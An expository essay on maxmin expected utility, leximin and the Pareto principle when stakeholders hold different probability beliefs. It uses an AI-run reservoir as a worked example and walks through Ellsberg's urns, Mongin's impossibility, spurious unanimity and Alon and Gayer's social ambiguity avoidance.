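# Maximin and leximin for AI systems whose stakeholders disagree about probabilities

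## Ambiguity, conflicting beliefs and the meanings of maximin

Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst case is least bad. "Worst case" has different meanings in two literatures. In the theory of decision under uncertainty, it means the least favourable assignment of probabilities. In welfare economics and political philosophy, where the idea is associated with John Rawls, it means the person who ends up with the least. Leximin refines the second version by breaking ties in favour of the option that is better for the next worst-off person.

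Both versions come up when one agent has to choose for a group whose members want different things and expect different things to happen. Economists call such an agent a social planner and usually have a government in mind. *Robust Social Planning* (Mudekereza, 2025) opens with the example of AI regulation, where a policymaker has to act on conflicting forecasts from experts, some of whom foresee medical advances and others lost jobs or even human extinction. An AI system can also be the planner, for instance when it controls a resource that several parties share.

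### States, acts and expected utility

Decision theorists usually lay out a choice as a table. The columns are states of the world, the ways things might turn out that the chooser cannot control. The rows are acts, the options open to the chooser. Each act leads to some outcome in each state, and the outcome's utility is a number that measures how good it is for the person concerned.

Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, works through the case of someone wondering whether to live on a boat for a year. If the boat proves seaworthy the year has a utility of 200, and if not, 20. Staying at home has a utility of 100 either way. Someone who thinks the boat has an even chance of being seaworthy values the year afloat at 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, and should go. That figure is the act's expected utility: the utility in each state, multiplied by the probability of that state, and then added up. For an act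 f and a belief p, where a belief (or prior) is a probability distribution over the states,

EUₚ(f) = Σ p(s) × u(f(s)), with the sum running over all states s.

A second person with the same utilities, who gives the boat only a 0.4 chance of being seaworthy, gets 92 from the same calculation and stays at home. Both choices are consistent with expected utility theory. In subjective expected utility theory, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954, the probabilities are the person's own, and an observer can infer them from the bets the person would accept. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy his axioms of rationality acts as if they were maximizing expected utility under a single probability distribution.

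### Ambiguity and Ellsberg's two urns

In 1921, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the chooser knows the probabilities, from uncertainty, where the chooser does not. Savage's theory leaves little room for this distinction, since it requires even a person with almost no evidence to act on exact probabilities. Ambiguity is the current term for uncertainty that does not seem to fit this theory, where people neither know which probability distribution is right nor agree on one.

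*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices of this kind. The simplest example uses two urns, with numbers here from *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986). Each urn holds 100 red or black balls. The bettor knows that urn A holds 50 of each colour but is told nothing about the mix in urn B. A bet on a colour from either urn pays $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn. Many people do not care which colour they bet on, but would rather bet on urn A than on urn B.

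No single probability distribution fits that pattern. Someone who prefers urn A for a bet on black must think the chance of black from urn B is below one half. The same person prefers urn A for a bet on red, so they must think the chance of red from urn B is below one half too. But every ball in urn B is black or red, so the two chances must add up to 1.

The violated axiom is Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires that a preference between two acts not depend on states in which both acts pay the same. Hill (2018) traces the conflict in *Decision under Uncertainty*. Suppose someone draws one ball from each urn. A bet on black from A and a bet on black from B pay the same whenever the two balls match, so only the mismatched draws should count. In those draws, black from A goes with red from B, so a bet on black from A pays the same as a bet on red from B. The sure-thing principle therefore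 requires anyone who prefers urn A for black to prefer urn B for red. Most people who prefer urn A for black do not prefer urn B for red. When Ellsberg put such choices to leading theorists, several of them, including Savage, broke the axioms and stood by their answers.

*Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) notes that experimenters have since found the same behaviour many times. But some people prefer the unknown urn, and Hill points out that people tend to bet on it when there are ten possible colours instead of two. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered language models, including small open ones such as Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B, a choice between an urn with 25 red and 25 black balls and an urn of 50 balls in an unspecified mix. Most chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people typically do. The experiment tested how these models respond to a gamble of their own, so it doesn't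 settle how a system should choose for others.

### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed an explanation for the preference for urn A. A person who knows too little about urn B to settle on one probability keeps a whole set of them in view, and, being averse to uncertainty, values each bet by the lowest expected utility that any member of the set gives it. This is maxmin expected utility. Where C is the set of beliefs, the value of an act f is

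V(f) = min EUₚ(f), with p ranging over C,

and the person chooses the act with the highest V.

Suppose winning a bet has utility 100, losing has utility 0, and the person thinks the chance of black from urn B is between 0.3 and 0.7. For a bet on black, the worst belief is that the chance of black is 0.3, so the bet is worth 30. For a bet on red, the worst belief is that the chance of black is 0.7, which leaves 0.3 for red, so this bet is also worth 30. Either bet on urn A is worth 50. The person therefore prefers urn A for both colours, as Ellsberg's subjects did. These preferences don't contradict each other, because the two bets on urn B have different worst beliefs.

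Gilboa and Schmeidler also proved that preferences fit this formula exactly when they satisfy five axioms. Three are routine: the person can rank all acts consistently, the ranking has no sudden jumps, and an act at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The two distinctive axioms are certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion. Certainty-independence requires that blending two acts with the same sure outcome, in the same proportion, not reverse their order. Uncertainty aversion requires that someone indifferent between two acts like a blend of them at least as much as either one. A blend can appeal because it hedges against not knowing what the urn contains. If a fair coin decides whether the bet on urn B is on black or on red, the chance of winning is one half whatever the urn contains, and the value rises from 30 to 50.

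How cautious the rule is depends on the set of beliefs. If the person considers every mix in urn B possible, black has zero probability under the worst belief, so a bet on black is worth less than the same bet on an urn known to hold one black ball and 99 white ones. Hill reports that this is a common complaint about the rule. One reply is that people may leave out some beliefs that their evidence allows. But then the set reflects both what they believe and how much uncertainty they are willing to bear, and the formula does not separate the two. A milder rule values an act by a weighted average of its lowest and highest expected utility over the set. Mudekereza points out that maxmin expected utility is the most cautious member of this family, with all the weight on the lowest.

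### The reservoir

For a group, the obvious source of the set of beliefs is its members' own beliefs. Alon and Gayer (2016), in *Utilitarian Preferences with Multiple Priors*, assume that every individual follows Savage's theory and so has one utility function and one belief. No individual faces ambiguity, but the group does because its members' beliefs differ. Alon and Gayer's axiom of social ambiguity avoidance leads a cautious planner to take every one of those beliefs into account.

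Suppose an AI system runs a reservoir for a town and the farmers around it. The coming season will be wet or dry. The town gives a wet season a probability of 0.6, and the farmers give it 0.2. The system can choose among three acts. It can HOLD the water, which suits the farmers but exposes the town to flooding if the season is wet. It can LOWER the reservoir, which keeps the town safe but leaves the farmers short of water. Or it can SHARE, lowering the reservoir and pumping water to the farms at the town's expense.

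| Act | Town, if wet | Town, if dry | Farmers, if wet | Farmers, if dry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOLD | 10 | 80 | 60 | 90 |
| LOWER | 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| SHARE | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The numbers are utilities, and they are assumed to be comparable, so ten points for the town are as large a gain as ten points for the farmers. This assumption goes beyond expected utility theory, which fixes each person's utilities only up to a choice of zero and unit, much as temperature can be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The town's preferences alone therefore don't determine how its points convert into the farmers'. Without comparability, adding the two groups' utilities or asking which group is worse off would be meaningless. *Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs* (Hayashi and Lombardi, 2016) also assumes it.

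Using its own probabilities, the town expects 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 80 = 38 from HOLD, 80 from LOWER and 50 from SHARE. The farmers, using theirs, expect 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 90 = 84 from HOLD, 40 from LOWER and 50 from SHARE. Each group therefore ranks the other's favourite last.

### Two rules with one name

One way to apply maximin is to add up the two groups' utilities and score each option by the lower of its expected totals under the two groups' beliefs about the weather. With equal weights, HOLD gives a total of 70 in a wet season and 170 in a dry one. Its expected total is 0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 170 = 150 under the farmers' belief and 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 170 = 110 under the town's, so it scores 110. LOWER gives a total of 120 and SHARE a total of 100 in either season, so those are their scores whatever the beliefs, and LOWER ranks first.

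This is maximin over beliefs. The planner adds up people's utilities with fixed weights, then judges each act by the belief under which the expected total is lowest. *Preference Aggregation with a Robust Pareto Criterion* (Li 2022) studies such a planner, who considers the convex hull of the group's beliefs, meaning all weighted averages of the beliefs people hold. For the reservoir, this includes every probability of a wet season from 0.2 to 0.6. The extra beliefs do not change the answer, because the expected total from HOLD falls steadily as a wet season becomes more likely and is still lowest at 0.6. They would matter to a planner who had to pick one belief, because HOLD has a higher expected total than LOWER whenever the probability of a wet season is below one half, and the town's and the farmers' probabilities are on opposite sides of one half.

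The other way to apply maximin is over people. It calculates each group's expected utility using that group's own belief, then scores the act by the lower of the two instead of adding them. HOLD scores 38, the town's expected utility, and LOWER scores 40, the farmers'. SHARE wins because it gives both groups 50.

| Act | Maximin over beliefs (lowest expected total) | Maximin over people (lowest expected utility of a group) |
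|---|---|---|
| HOLD | 110 | 38 |
| LOWER | **120** | 40 |
| SHARE | 100 | **50** |

The two winners, LOWER and SHARE, each give the same utilities in a wet season as in a dry one, so no belief about the weather, however pessimistic, can favour one over the other. In moving from LOWER to SHARE, the town loses 30 points and the farmers gain 10. That is a loss of 20 under a rule that adds utilities, but an improvement from 40 to 50 under a rule that ranks options by the utility of the worst-off group. The two rules would still disagree if the farmers adopted the town's forecast of 0.6, because LOWER would still have the highest total and SHARE would still be best for the worst-off group.

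Hayashi and Lombardi keep the two kinds of caution apart in their formulas. In one of them, the planner values an act by

min over α of Σ αᵢ × (min over σᵢ of person i's expected utility),

where the αᵢ are the weights people receive, adding up to 1, and σᵢ is a belief the planner uses on person i's behalf. The inner minimum runs over a set of beliefs, and the larger that set, the more averse the planner is to uncertainty. The outer minimum runs over a set of weights, and the larger that set, the more averse the planner is to inequality. If the planner allows each person only their own belief but permits every possible set of weights, all the weight falls on whoever expects least, and the result is maximin over people.

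Their second formula applies one belief at a time to the whole society. If the weights are fixed at one half each and the belief can be any the group holds, the formula gives half of each total above (55 for HOLD, 60 for LOWER, 50 for SHARE), so it ranks the options the same way as maximin over beliefs. A planner can also widen the sets of beliefs and weights together, to be cautious about both the weather and inequality.

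When an AI system's stakeholders disagree about probabilities, the question of whether it should use maximin splits into two. The first is whether it should judge each act by the belief in the group that is least favourable to that act. The second is whether it should judge each act by how the worst-off person fares, with or without leximin's tie-breaking rule.

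## Why unanimous agreement misleads when beliefs differ

The Pareto principle requires a planner to prefer one act to another whenever every member of the group does. A planner might therefore avoid choosing between rules where everyone agrees, but the town and the farmers rank every pair of HOLD, LOWER and SHARE in opposite ways, so the principle does not help there. It looks hard to dispute where people do agree, and it has a far-reaching consequence when they also share the same probabilities.

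### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi studied choices among lotteries, meaning gambles with known odds that everyone accepts. Suppose each person maximizes expected utility, the planner does so too, and the planner obeys the Pareto principle, which here includes being indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone else is. Then, as Mongin and Pivato explain in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, the planner's utility for a lottery p must have the form

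W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b,

where Uᵢ(p) is person i's expected utility, each weight aᵢ is positive, and b is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. So the planner has to add up people's utilities with fixed weights, although none of the assumptions mentions adding.

Harsanyi took this as support for utilitarianism. Amartya Sen objected that the utilities in the formula describe how people choose among gambles and need not measure how well off they are. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights, because doubling all of one person's utilities and halving that person's weight gives the same ranking.

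### Mongin's impossibility

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on the probabilities. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that the result fails if people follow Savage's theory and hold different beliefs. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015, written in 1997) describes two versions of the problem. Under the weak Pareto principle, which applies only when everyone strictly prefers the same act, the planner has to copy one person's beliefs or one person's utility function, and Mongin calls either case dictatorship. Under the strong principle, which also applies when some people are indifferent, no planner can meet all the conditions.

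The reservoir shows where the trouble comes from. As in Harsanyi's proof, the Pareto principle forces the planner to value acts by a weighted sum of people's expected utilities, but each group's expected utility now uses its own belief. Write T for the town's utility and F for the farmers'. With equal weights, the value of an act is

0.6 × T(wet) + 0.4 × T(dry) + 0.2 × F(wet) + 0.8 × F(dry).

In a wet season, a point for the town counts three times as much as a point for the farmers (0.6 against 0.2). In a dry season, it counts half as much (0.4 against 0.8). But a planner with one belief and one utility function has to trade the town's points for the farmers' at the same rate in both seasons. Changing the groups' overall weights doesn't help, since doubling the farmers' weight, for example, changes the rates to 1.5 and 0.25, and the first is still six times the second. The rates stop conflicting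 only if the groups come to share a belief or one group's weight falls to zero. Hayashi and Lombardi illustrate this with Amy, who expects sun, and Bob, who expects rain. The Pareto principle favours giving more to Amy if it is sunny and more to Bob if it rains.

These shifting weights can make a bet look like a gain for society. Suppose the AI system has chosen SHARE, and the two groups ask it to enforce a side contract. The farmers will give the town 20 points if the season is wet, and the town will give the farmers 20 if it is dry. The town would then have 70 in a wet season and 30 in a dry one, and the farmers the reverse. Based on their own beliefs, the town expects 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 30 = 54, and the farmers expect 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 70 = 62. Both prefer the contract to the 50 each group gets from SHARE alone, but the total is 100 in either season with or without it.

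The Pareto principle requires the system to prefer the contract. Maximin over beliefs does not favour it, because the total is the same in both seasons, so that rule violates the principle too. Mongin and Pivato report that the impossibility remains even if the planner replaces expected utility with the much weaker requirement of preferring an act whose outcome is better in every state. Maximin over people does favour the contract, since the lower expected utility rises from 50 to 54. But under the contract, one group will end up with 30 whatever the weather.

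### The duel

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, give an example with higher stakes. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, and either can still back out. Each gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which is fatal. A man who thinks his chance of winning is p expects

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−5) = 6p − 5,

which is above zero only if p is more than 5/6, or about 83%. Each man is at least 85% sure that he will win, so each expects at least 0.1 from fighting and prefers the duel. The Pareto principle therefore requires society to prefer it too.

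The two opponents' chances of winning can add up to at most 1, but their estimates add up to at least 1.7. If they had similar beliefs, at least one would back out. Both agree to go ahead because they want opposite outcomes and each expects to get the one they want.

Mongin calls agreement on an act spurious unanimity when it arises only because people differ in both beliefs and wants, and the differences cancel. His example is a bridge from a poor, traditional country to a richer neighbour. Some of the poor country's people want the bridge because they dislike the old way of life and expect the bridge to end it. The rest want it because they value that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. Mongin argues that a planner must base any ranking of acts on the reasons people have. Here those reasons conflict, so the shared preference doesn't settle what the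 planner should do.

Such cases are easy to construct. Suppose two people rank two outcomes in opposite ways, and the first thinks an event more likely than not while the second thinks it less likely than not. One arrangement delivers the first person's favourite outcome if the event happens and the second person's favourite if it doesn't. Both people will prefer this to the reverse arrangement. Mongin shows that in Savage's framework, if two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways, any difference in their beliefs produces infinitely many such cases.

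### Three restrictions on the Pareto principle

Gilboa and colleagues conclude only that the men's agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that the duel should be stopped. They propose that society follow unanimous judgments only about acts for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. Their formal condition concerns unanimous indifference, and Mongin and Pivato extend it to preference. The condition does not apply to the duel, because the men disagree about who will win. If the men instead proposed to let a fair coin decide who dies, both would have an expected utility of −2 and prefer to do nothing, and society would have to agree with them. Under this condition, a planner can again maximize expected utility, using a weighted sum of people's utilities and a weighted average of their beliefs. But Hayashi and Lombardi note that the condition relies on many events having probabilities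 everyone agrees on. The town and the farmers disagree about the season, so they would have no such events.

A less strict test allows people to disagree about the odds as long as their disagreement isn't what makes the deal attractive. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, count a unanimous preference only if there is a single belief that would lead everyone affected to prefer the act if they all held it. No one has to hold that belief. The duel fails this test because the first man needs his chance of winning to be above 5/6, while the second needs that same chance to be below 1/6. The side contract also fails, because the town gains only if a wet season is more likely than not, and the farmers only if it is less likely than not.

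The test does allow people to share risks. In one of the paper's examples, Agnes thinks her start-up has a 90% chance of success but doesn't want to risk her own million dollars. Barry, an investor, thinks the chance is 30% and offers the million in return for half the profit. Agnes gains on average at any chance above zero and Barry gains if it is above about 18%, so the deal would pass under any shared estimate above about 18%.

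*Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2013) compares the no-betting test with a stricter one, Unanimity Pareto, which requires everyone affected to gain according to every person's belief. Agnes and Barry pass this test too, but Ada and Babbage may not. Ada offers three years of 16-hour days instead of money, and thinks success is 90% likely. Babbage thinks it is 30% likely and is happy to invest, but at those odds he would tell his own daughter not to do the work. If Ada would turn the deal down at 30%, it fails Unanimity Pareto but passes the no-betting test, since both would accept it at 90%.

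A less dangerous duel separates the tests in the same way. Suppose the men fight only to first blood, and losing has a utility of −0.5. Each gains if his chance of winning is above one third, so both would fight if they agreed that the odds were even. But if each is 85% sure of winning, each gives the other a 15% chance and expects the other to lose 0.275 in utility. If each is 60% sure, each gives the other a 40% chance and expects the other to gain 0.1.

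| Does unanimity count in favour of fighting? | To the death, each 85% sure | To first blood, each 85% sure | To first blood, each 60% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto principle | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agreed probabilities only | No | No | No |
| Some shared belief supports it | No | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone gains under every belief | No | No | Yes |

A "no" means only that the planner must decide on other grounds. With equal weights, a duel to the death has a total utility of −4 whoever wins, so a planner who adds utilities rejects it whatever the planner believes about who will win. A duel to first blood has a total utility of 0.5 whoever wins, so the same planner approves it even where two of the three tests give it no support.

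A planner who sees that everyone wants a deal also needs less information to apply the no-betting test, which requires knowing their utilities but not their beliefs, than to apply unanimity Pareto, which requires both. But Gayer and colleagues show that the no-betting test, unlike unanimity Pareto, can approve a move from one act to a second, and from the second to a third, without approving a move from the first to the third.

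Some economists think it is a mistake to discount agreement at all. *Regulation based on differences in beliefs* considers a regulator who decides which trades to allow, and sets three conditions: the regulator should allow trades between people with identical beliefs, allow unrelated trades of this kind to take place together, and allow each of two unrelated trades on its own if it allows them together. The only policy that meets all three is to allow every trade. This is a serious problem for a market regulator, but it matters less for a system choosing one act for a whole group, because that system isn't approving private deals that people can bundle and split.

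Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, note that other economists keep the full Pareto principle for any collective decision. The drawback is that society's choices no longer maximize expected utility.

### When people are unsure of their own beliefs

The conflict can remain even when people are less certain, because their views may still not overlap. In the simplest model, each person has a set of beliefs and ranks one act at least as high as another only if the first does at least as well under every belief in the set. Eric Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that a planner who follows the Pareto principle can then give everyone a positive weight only if all the sets share at least one belief.

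Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, finds that even an overlap may not be enough. In his model, some beliefs seem more plausible to a person than others. Each belief p has a penalty c(p), which is zero for the beliefs the person finds most plausible and larger for the rest. The person ranks f at least as high as g if

EUₚ(f) + c(p) ≥ EUₚ(g) for every belief p.

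An implausible belief carries a large penalty, which makes the condition easier to meet, so such a belief rarely prevents someone from ranking f above g. Nakamura proves that the planner's penalty for a belief must be at least as large as each person's penalty multiplied by that person's weight. The planner must also give some belief a penalty of zero, so everyone with a positive weight must give that belief a penalty of zero too. This means they all find it most plausible.

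Suppose the town thinks 0.60 is the most plausible probability of a wet season, the farmers think it is 0.59, and both consider nearby values almost as plausible. The planner still has to ignore either the town or the farmers. The proof assumes that for each person there is a pair of outcomes that only that person cares about. It also uses the full Pareto principle, so the result adds to the case for restricting that principle.

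Spurious unanimity can arise even when people have the same set of beliefs. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) studies people who withhold judgment. It considers the principle that if nobody judges X to be at least as good as Y, society shouldn't either, which sounds as harmless as Pareto's. In the paper's example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which gives each of them 0. The reform gives Ann 30 and Bob −70 in one state, and Ann −70 and Bob 30 in the other. Both think the probability of the first state is between 0.2 and 0.8.

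At a probability of 0.8, Ann expects 10 from the reform, so she can't judge the status quo at least as good. Bob can't either, because he expects 10 at 0.2. Under the principle, society then can't judge it at least as good either. But the reform gives the two of them a total of −40 in either state, so with equal weights the status quo is better whatever the probabilities. Ann and Bob share a set of beliefs but rely on opposite ends of it. Kurata and Nakamura prove that if people share a set of more than one belief, the principle gives weight to only one person's wants. They avoid the problem by applying the principle only where people's wants don't conflict.

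### Complementary ignorance

All these repairs give agreement more weight when people agree about probabilities. But people may agree only because each lacks information that another has. Mongin and Pivato (2019), in *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty*, call this complementary ignorance.

Their earlier survey has a numerical example, adapted here to use pumps in place of abstract states. One of three pumps at a reservoir has a fault. Two engineers initially put the chances at 49% for the left pump, 2% for the middle one and 49% for the right one. A crew has time to open either the two outer pumps or the middle one, and finding the fault is worth 100 to both engineers. One engineer then learns that the fault isn't in the right pump, and the other learns that it isn't in the left one. Each now gives the middle pump a chance of about 4% and the remaining outer pump about 96%. They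 agree that the crew should open the outer pumps and agree on the chance of success, but if they combined what they had learned, they would know that the fault is in the middle pump.

The engineers want the same thing, so their agreement doesn't come from opposite wants and beliefs cancelling out. Their choice passes all three tests because they agree on the odds of success and both gain under either belief. Maximin over beliefs leads to the same mistake, because both beliefs give the outer pumps a 96% chance of success and using the least favourable one doesn't change the result.

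The planner could pool what the engineers know before applying any rule. *Bayesian social aggregation (2024)*, the published version of Pivato and Tchouante's paper, points out that a planner who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the 2004 condition can also see which states each person has ruled out. Pooling this knowledge solves the pump problem, but it helps less when evidence makes a state less likely without ruling it out, since different evidence can lead to the same probability.

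Sometimes the planner can infer the missing evidence from how people got it. Mongin describes an urn with very few white balls. Two people each draw a ball, look at it and put it back, without seeing the other's draw. If both say that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd, each must have drawn a white one, so the total is two. An observer who knows the set-up should therefore reject their unanimous view. If the two tell each other their probabilities, they can make the same inference and correct themselves.

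Mongin and Pivato's solution doesn't derive society's beliefs about disputed matters from individual beliefs. Pivato and Tchouante defend this separation by arguing that what to believe is a question about evidence, while how to weigh people's interests is an ethical question, so one theorem need not cover both. The planner must therefore get its beliefs about disputed matters from somewhere else.

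## Social ambiguity avoidance and the rule it leads to

Alon and Gayer derive society's beliefs from those of its members, even though the members disagree. They assume that each individual maximizes expected utility and that society follows maxmin expected utility, with a utility function u₀ and a set of beliefs C. Their theorem assumes the maxmin rule rather than justifying it, and shows what u₀ and C must be if society also respects certain judgments of its members.

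C may contain a single belief, in which case society maximizes expected utility like everyone else. The maxmin assumption therefore allows society to be cautious but doesn't require it.

### Bets with a prize everyone wants

Two of the three axioms concern bets on events. Suppose a regional fund offers a grant that would help both the town and the farmers, and the AI system running the reservoir can choose the condition under which the fund pays. The bet b(E) brings the grant if event E happens and nothing otherwise. If the grant has utility 1 for each group and no grant has utility 0, a group's expected utility from b(E) is the probability it gives to E. The groups can then value a bet differently only if they disagree about how likely the event is.

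Alon and Gayer also need events whose probability everyone agrees on. In Li's restatement, these come from dividing the possibilities into several events that each person considers equally likely. The town and the farmers can't do this with the season, but they can with a draw from ten numbered balls, provided both trust the draw. For any three of the numbers, both then agree that the probability of drawing one of them is 0.3.

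Lottery Pareto applies to acts f and g whose outcomes depend only on events of agreed probability. If everyone prefers f, society must too. Where EUᵢ is person i's expected utility using i's own belief and ≻ means that society prefers the first act,

if EUᵢ(f) > EUᵢ(g) for every person i, then f ≻ g.

Likelihood Pareto applies to any two events E and F. If everyone thinks E at least as likely as F, society must consider a bet on E at least as good as a bet on F. Where pᵢ is person i's belief and ≿ means "at least as good as",

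if pᵢ(E) ≥ pᵢ(F) for every person i, then b(E) ≿ b(F).

The objection about spurious unanimity applies to neither axiom, because beliefs cannot differ in the cases Lottery Pareto covers and wants cannot differ in the cases Likelihood Pareto covers.

Social ambiguity avoidance compares an event E of agreed probability with any other event F:

if pᵢ(E) > pᵢ(F) for at least one person i, then b(E) ≻ b(F).

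Here a single person's judgment is enough, whatever the others think.

### The 0.3 bet

Suppose the system can have the fund pay out on a draw with an agreed chance of 0.3, or on a wet season.

| Probability of getting the grant | Draw | Wet season |
|---|---|---|
| According to the town | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| According to the farmers | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Average of the two beliefs | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The town prefers to bet on a wet season, which it thinks is twice as likely to pay as the draw, but the farmers prefer the draw. Likelihood Pareto doesn't apply, because the groups disagree about which event is more likely. A planner who used the average belief would bet on a wet season, but social ambiguity avoidance requires the draw, because the farmers give a wet season a probability below 0.3.

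The number of people on each side makes no difference. If 999 people out of a thousand give a wet season a probability of 0.6 and one person gives it 0.2, the average is 0.5996, almost twice the chance offered by the draw. Society must still choose the draw, and would have to choose it at any agreed chance above 0.2. So one sceptic can stop the other 999 from betting on a wet season. One enthusiast couldn't make the others bet on it, because if 999 people gave a wet season 0.2 and one gave it 0.6, the bet would still be worth 0.2. The enthusiast's belief would, however, lower the value of a bet on a dry season from 0.8 to 0.4.

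### From the axioms to the rule

Alon and Gayer's theorem has two steps. In the first, Lottery Pareto and Likelihood Pareto hold together exactly when two things are true of society. Its utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities,

u₀ = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ,

apart from a constant that makes no difference, where no weight λᵢ is negative and at least one is positive. And every belief in C lies in the convex hull of the beliefs p₁, …, pₙ that people hold.

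The weighted sum comes from Lottery Pareto, because acts with agreed odds are lotteries in Harsanyi's sense and his argument applies to them. Pivato and Tchouante (2022) also derive a weighted sum of utilities, but without restricting society's beliefs. Their Pareto axiom applies only to sequences of acts along which everyone's probabilities come ever closer together. The town and the farmers disagree about how much rain will fall, for instance, but both would put the chance that the total is an odd number of hundredths of a millimetre at about one half.

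Likelihood Pareto keeps society's beliefs within the hull. Suppose C included a 0.7 chance of a wet season, which is higher than anyone's estimate. Society would then value a bet on a dry season at no more than 0.3. But the town gives a dry season a 0.4 chance and the farmers give it 0.8, so both think it at least as likely as a draw with an agreed chance of 0.4. Likelihood Pareto therefore requires society to consider the bet at least as good as that draw. Similarly, C cannot include a 0.1 chance of a wet season, because everyone gives a wet season at least 0.2.

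This first step still leaves society many options. It could use every probability from 0.2 to 0.6, only those from 0.3 to 0.5, or just the average, 0.4. It could even adopt the town's belief and ignore the farmers'.

Social ambiguity avoidance, the second step, removes that freedom and makes C equal to the whole hull. Suppose the lowest chance of a wet season in C were 0.25. Society would then prefer a bet on a wet season to a draw with an agreed chance of 0.22. But the farmers think the draw is more likely to pay, so society has to prefer the draw. C must therefore extend down to 0.2. The town gives a dry season only a 0.4 chance, so the same argument for a bet on a dry season shows that C must extend up to a 0.6 chance of a wet season.

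The result is maximin over beliefs. Although the hull contains infinitely many beliefs, the lowest value of an act always occurs at a belief that some individual holds. HOLD has an expected total of 110 under the town's belief and 150 under the farmers'. Under the belief halfway between them, its expected total is halfway too, at 130. A weighted average of beliefs always gives the same weighted average of expected totals, and an average can't be lower than the lowest number in it. Society's value for an act f is therefore

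V(f) = min over i of [λ₁ × EU(u₁, pᵢ) + … + λₙ × EU(uₙ, pᵢ)],

where EU(uⱼ, pᵢ) is the expected utility of f for person j, calculated with person i's belief. For a thousand people, a system has to check a thousand beliefs for each act. It applies one person's belief to everyone's utilities, and that person can change from one act to the next. The town's belief sets the value of HOLD, for example, while the farmers' belief sets the value of a bet on a wet season.

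### Weights and the worst off

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. With equal weights, the reservoir system chooses LOWER. If the farmers' weight doubles, HOLD rises from 110 to 182 and LOWER only from 120 to 160, so the system chooses HOLD. It satisfies all three axioms with either set of weights. Even a person with zero weight still has their belief included in the hull, so society can judge an act by the belief of someone whose welfare it ignores.

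Nor does the theorem give any priority to whoever is worst off. The minimum in the formula runs over beliefs, and inside it people's utilities simply add up. No choice of fixed weights would make the system select SHARE, the option that maximin over people favours. Write a for the town's weight and b for the farmers'. HOLD has its lowest value under the town's belief, and the three acts are worth

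HOLD: 38a + 72b; LOWER: 80a + 40b; SHARE: 50a + 50b.

SHARE beats LOWER only if b is more than three times a, and it beats HOLD only if a is more than 1.8 times b. These conditions cannot both hold. Leximin also selects SHARE, so leximin does not follow from the three axioms either.

### One criterion in place of three axioms

Li replaces the three axioms with a single condition, the obvious belief-free Pareto criterion. It starts from a set of reasonable beliefs, which for a group can be the convex hull of its members' beliefs. Society must prefer f to g if, for some belief q in the set,

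EU(uᵢ(f), p) > EU(uᵢ(g), q) for every person i and every belief p in the set.

In other words, under at least one belief, g does worse for every person than f does under any belief. A matching condition covers weak preference.

In the grant example, a draw with an agreed chance of 0.3 is worth 0.3 to both groups under every belief, while a bet on a wet season is worth 0.2 to both under the farmers' belief. The criterion therefore requires society to prefer the draw, as does social ambiguity avoidance. The criterion does not rank HOLD, LOWER and SHARE against each other, because in each pair one group does better from the first act under every belief and the other group does not. The planner needs weights to rank them.

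Li proves that a planner who uses maxmin expected utility meets this criterion exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities and its set of beliefs is the set of all reasonable beliefs. Alon and Gayer reach the same rule in two steps. Li also shows that the criterion makes society averse to ambiguity even without assuming maxmin. The criterion already contains the maxmin comparison, which makes this result less surprising. When people all have the same utilities, f beats g under the criterion exactly when the lowest expected utility of f is higher than that of g.

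### When the world has only three states

The two sets of conditions lead to the same rule in the setting Alon and Gayer use, which has infinitely many states. Li shows that they can come apart when the number of states is finite. In his example there are three states and two people. The first person thinks the states equally likely. The second rules out the first state and gives the other two a probability of one half each. There are four possible outcomes, with these utilities:

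| Outcome | First person | Second person | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | 3.06 |

Society's utilities match the second person's except for outcome 4, which that person likes least and society likes most. Society's utilities are not a weighted sum of the two people's utilities. We can compare a safe act, which gives outcome 3 in every state, with a risky one, which gives outcomes 3, 1 and 4 in the three states.

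| Expected utility | First person | Second person | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe act | 1.58 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Risky act, first person's belief | 1.19 | 0.38 | 1.73 |
| Risky act, second person's belief | 1.00 | 0.28 | 2.31 |

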